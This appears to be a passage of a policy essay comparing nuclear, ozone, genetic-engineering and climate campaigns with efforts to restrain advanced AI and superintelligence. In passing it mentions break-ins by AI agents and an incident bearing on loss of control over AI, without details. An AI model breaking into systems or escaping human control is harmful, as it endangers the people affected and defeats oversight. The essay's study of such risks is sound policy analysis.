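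Wittner (2004), in *The Power of Protest*, argues that governments left to themselves tend to pursue nuclear weapons, and that mass protest has repeatedly forced them to retreat. Kennedy's science adviser gave SANE and Women Strike for Peace the main credit for the 1963 test ban treaty, and his national security adviser said it "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Officials may give protesters too much credit in hindsight, but private remarks from the time also support Wittner. In 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he saw a halt in nuclear testing as a way to change that.

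However, Kennedy had other reasons for wanting a ban. Burr and Montford show that he hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. He had supported a ban since 1956, and most American voters were not pushing him towards one. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* cites a Gallup poll from July 1961 in which the public approved of testing by two to one. The pressure came from foreign opinion and an organised minority at home. One of that minority's leaders, SANE co-chair Norman Cousins, also worked in private, carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helping to write the speech that restarted the talks.

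The treaty did what the fallout campaign had asked. According to History News Network, the average amount of radioactive strontium in baby teeth fell by half within four years. The treaty did much less to limit the arms race. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising vigorous underground testing, which went on for three more decades. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, add that the treaty also reduced public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Wittner concedes this point in a 2023 essay that OpEdNews republished.

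### Experts, the freeze and the missile treaties

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) explains arms control differently, as the work of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, a diagnosis of a problem and a policy they want governments to adopt. Its main example is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. The reasoning behind the treaty was far from obvious. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired at it might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. American strategists and scientists worked this out, their government made it the basis for negotiation, and Soviet leaders eventually accepted it.

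Wittner and Adler mostly explain different treaties, so both could be right. Ordinary people could understand that fallout was poisoning milk, but hardly anyone would have marched against missile defence for upsetting the strategic balance. Even so, residents of several American cities protested in the late 1960s when the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, much as people now oppose data centres. Adler mentions in a footnote that SANE sometimes helped the arms controllers, although it had a radically different idea of peace.

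The public returned to the subject in the early 1980s, after Reagan began a large nuclear build-up. Campaigners asked both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it (von Hippel 2004, *Better Active Today than Radioactive Tomorrow*). Reagan at first suggested that Moscow was manipulating the protesters, but he soon began saying that a nuclear war could not be won. In October 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. In 1987 he and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty removing all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

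Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed. Reagan never accepted the freeze. His administration put hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe despite enormous protests, then traded them for Soviet missiles. A freeze would have left the Soviet missiles in place and might have prevented that bargain. In *Dreams for a Decade*, Freeman gives activists a significant part in ending the Cold War but notes that Reagan and Gorbachev also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so they may have needed less persuading than Wittner thinks. In a statistical analysis in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. That is good evidence for part of Wittner's claim, but a government can seek talks without wanting them to succeed.

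Reagan's administration, for example, offered to cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union removed the ones it already had. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* reports that Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator, considered this "zero option" a ploy to win public support for the missiles, because officials expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted, Reagan's secretary of state thought backing out would be "political dynamite". The company heads who called for an AI slowdown in September 2026 might find it similarly awkward to refuse if China offered a verifiable one.

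Experts mattered in this case too. Gorbachev said the foreign peace movement had influenced his thinking, and singled out the joint work of Soviet and American scientists. One of the Soviet scientists advised him and got permission for an American environmental group to install seismometers around a Soviet test site. Few campaigners could have reached the Soviet leadership except through such scientists. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence think tank, argues that disarmament activism affects democracies far more than dictatorships. A movement in Soviet Kazakhstan did force the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, but by then Gorbachev was tolerating much more protest than China's government does today.

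The public lost interest when the Cold War ended. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In 2004 von Hippel wrote that about 2,000 American warheads were still ready to launch at Russia within 15 minutes.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Environmental groups publicised the idea. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and some manufacturers switched to other propellants before any law required it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, before anyone had observed the damage. Giving up these sprays was easy because shoppers could buy substitutes such as roll-on deodorant.

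In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC production by half. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. In 1990 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

Peter Haas, who did most to develop the idea of an epistemic community, considered the ozone scientists a leading example. His *Introduction* (1992) describes how such experts explain causes and effects to governments, help them see where their own interests lie, and propose policies. By Harrison's account, scientists advising the American environmental agency and the State Department persuaded their government to seek a stricter treaty. Harrison cites an estimate that, even if no other country joined, carrying out the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring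 it $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A government that believes it will get about $167 in benefits for every dollar spent needs little pressure from voters to act.

Companies made it easier to agree on regulation once they had something else to sell. By the mid-1980s DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, had realised that worldwide regulation could create a more profitable market for the substitutes it was developing. In Britain, Friends of the Earth organised a boycott of products containing CFCs, and the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. Harrison is unsure whether the boycott or the prospect of profit led the industry to change its position, and estimates that protest raised the chance of the stricter 1990 rules by only 1 to 10 percentage points.

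AI companies have no obvious substitute for their most advanced models. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence might come closest to providing one, because companies could keep selling and improving less powerful systems. If those systems earned nearly as much as companies expect from superintelligence, the industry would have less reason to fight the ban. But investors currently seem to expect the most advanced models to earn far more.

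### Two responses to genetic engineering

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers complied. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger, and not to do a few of the experiments. The American government turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

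The public had almost no part in the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, or in the safety rules scientists drew up at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Critics have objected ever since that the scientists were judging their own work, and that they left out biological weapons and most ethical questions. But the rules followed the evidence fairly well. The pause held, partly because there were few laboratories, most depended on public grants, and nobody was yet making much money from the research. The 2023 open letter asked AI labs for a similar pause, but no leading lab announced one.

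The European campaign against GM crops began among people who knew little about them. Activists had questioned the technology since the 1980s but had attracted little interest. The first GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, when an outbreak of mad cow disease was frightening shoppers, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Newspapers became much more hostile to GM food, and between 1996 and 1999 opposition to it rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023) covers the case at greater length, based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians.

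Several countries banned genetically modified (GM) crops that the European Union had approved. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and in June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began a halt in approvals that lasted several years. The biotechnology companies were rich and had lobbied hard, and Monsanto had spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign. The protests were mostly small, but the campaigners had allies in government, including Green parties, and support from farmers, consumer groups and churches. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

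These rules are hard to justify by the danger. Major scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved GM crops are riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Genetic Literacy Project's *Five reasons why the anti biotech movement is in retreat* (2024) compares claims that GM crops cause cancer to denial of climate change. The outlet is partisan, but most scientists agree with it on this point. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with GM crops. Europeans' distrust was understandable, since British ministers had assured them for years that beef was safe, but that was weak evidence that GM maize was dangerous. Europeans were much more willing to accept similar techniques in medicine, where they could see a benefit.

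The public campaigns against nuclear fallout and CFCs opposed real dangers, which scientists had identified before the public took them up. Public scrutiny can also be careful. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some genetic research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents questioned scientists. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules, and the city agreed.

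The Asilomar rules were also easier to change than the European GM rules. Scientists could loosen the Asilomar rules within a few years, while European politicians still found it difficult to approve GM crops two decades later. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone might want a rule that is as hard to remove as the GM rules, while those who doubt the danger would see the GM rules as a warning.

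*Go Mobilize* recommends that AI protesters talk about injustice more than risk, because anger at a villain moves people in a way that a probability of extinction does not. Opponents of GM crops, for example, called Monsanto "Monsatan". This is probably good advice for getting people to protest, but a campaign that succeeds by making people angry at technology companies won't necessarily lead to rules about loss of control.

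Harrison was cautious about the prospects for an AI pause in the near future, mainly because protesters had too few political allies. Harrison also judged that the AI industry was lobbying less than the biotechnology industry once had, but that is now out of date. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, while AI political committees, some of them on the safety side, spent more than half that amount on the 2026 congressional elections alone. Harrison also predicted that a shocking event could change opinion quickly even if it did little harm. The Hugging Face incident was much more relevant to loss of control than Dolly the cloned sheep was to genetically modified maize, yet it had produced no comparable change in American policy by December 2026. The change in Europe took about three years, so it may be too early to judge.

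### Climate change

In 1988 the scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and governments set up an international panel to review the evidence. Four years later they signed a climate convention. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than in 1990. Lack of awareness can hardly explain the rise. Judging by the Rethink Priorities survey, most British adults would name climate change as a likely cause of human extinction, and few would name AI. Campaigners could therefore make AI risk as well known as climate change and still see companies build superintelligence.

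Climate change is just as awkward a case for people who prefer to work through experts. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* cites the political scientist Bentley Allan, who found that scientists put climate change on the political agenda by presenting it as a security problem with uncertain but potentially catastrophic consequences. The scientists had a consensus, an official panel and regular access to governments, but governments still acted slowly. Fossil fuels supplied 84% of the world's energy, so cutting emissions meant changing almost everything people did.

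Campaigns have sometimes sped up national policy. Harrison thinks Britain's pledge to reach net zero emissions came one to three years sooner because of Extinction Rebellion, which blocked roads and bridges in London. But Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions, and cheap alternatives to fossil fuels have done more. China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate, says the growth of clean energy in China is a large part of why scientists have dropped some of the worst warming scenarios. Public concern contributed to this indirectly, since the German subsidies that helped create the early market for solar panels came from a government that included the Greens.

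The essay also describes what climate advocates got wrong. They spent years producing better graphs and more frightening warnings, and found that constant talk of doom left many people in denial or feeling helpless. Some expected a big enough disaster to force governments to act, but neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the Pakistan floods of 2022 did. The essay uses an explanation from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and workable ideas all at once. By that standard, AI had something like a crisis in July 2026 and has plenty of policy proposals, but its movement is still small. His explanation is plausible, although the climate movement grew very large without producing change fast enough.

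### How AI compares

| Case | Visible harm | Cost of restraint | Number of actors | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Fallout in food and baby teeth | Low, because tests could move underground | Three governments | Years, as fallout built up |
| Missiles in Europe | None since 1945, but easy to imagine | Moderate | Two governments | Unknown, because war could have come at any time |
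| CFCs | Ozone hole, from 1985 | Low once substitutes existed | A few large producers, about two dozen governments at first | Decades |
| GM crops in Europe | None demonstrated | Low for shoppers | A few seed companies, 15 governments | Ample |
| Climate change | Heatwaves and floods | Very high | Billions of emitters, nearly every government | Decades, much of it already gone |
| Advanced AI | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe | Very high | A few companies, two decisive governments | Unknown, possibly a few years |

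AI is most like nuclear arms control in the number of parties who have to agree, which is the most encouraging comparison in the table. The sacrifice required for restraint is probably closer to that of limiting climate change, and may seem larger because people hope AI will bring benefits they never expected from fossil fuels, such as a cure for cancer. Fear can also reduce support for restraint. Wittner warns that frightened people may support building more nuclear weapons, and a public that fears Chinese superintelligence might want the United States to build it first.

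Loss of control over AI has no equivalent of the strontium in children's teeth, which scientists could measure every year and parents could understand. Campaigners have to rely on incidents, so governments may be tempted to address only the kind of harm that incidents reveal. The 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, out of public sight. A law that stopped companies from releasing dangerous models but let them use the same models internally could hide the danger from AI in much the same way.

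Time may be the biggest difference. The test ban came nine years after the Lucky Dragon, and the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. If superintelligence is only a few years away, only the GM campaign was fast enough to be encouraging, and it had an advantage that AI campaigners lack. New GM crops needed official approval, so opponents only had to block that approval, and five governments were enough. American companies generally don't need permission to train or release a model, so opponents have to get a new law through Congress and past the president. If Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act passed, campaigners could try to persuade a regulator to withhold permission, which would probably be much easier than winning a ban.
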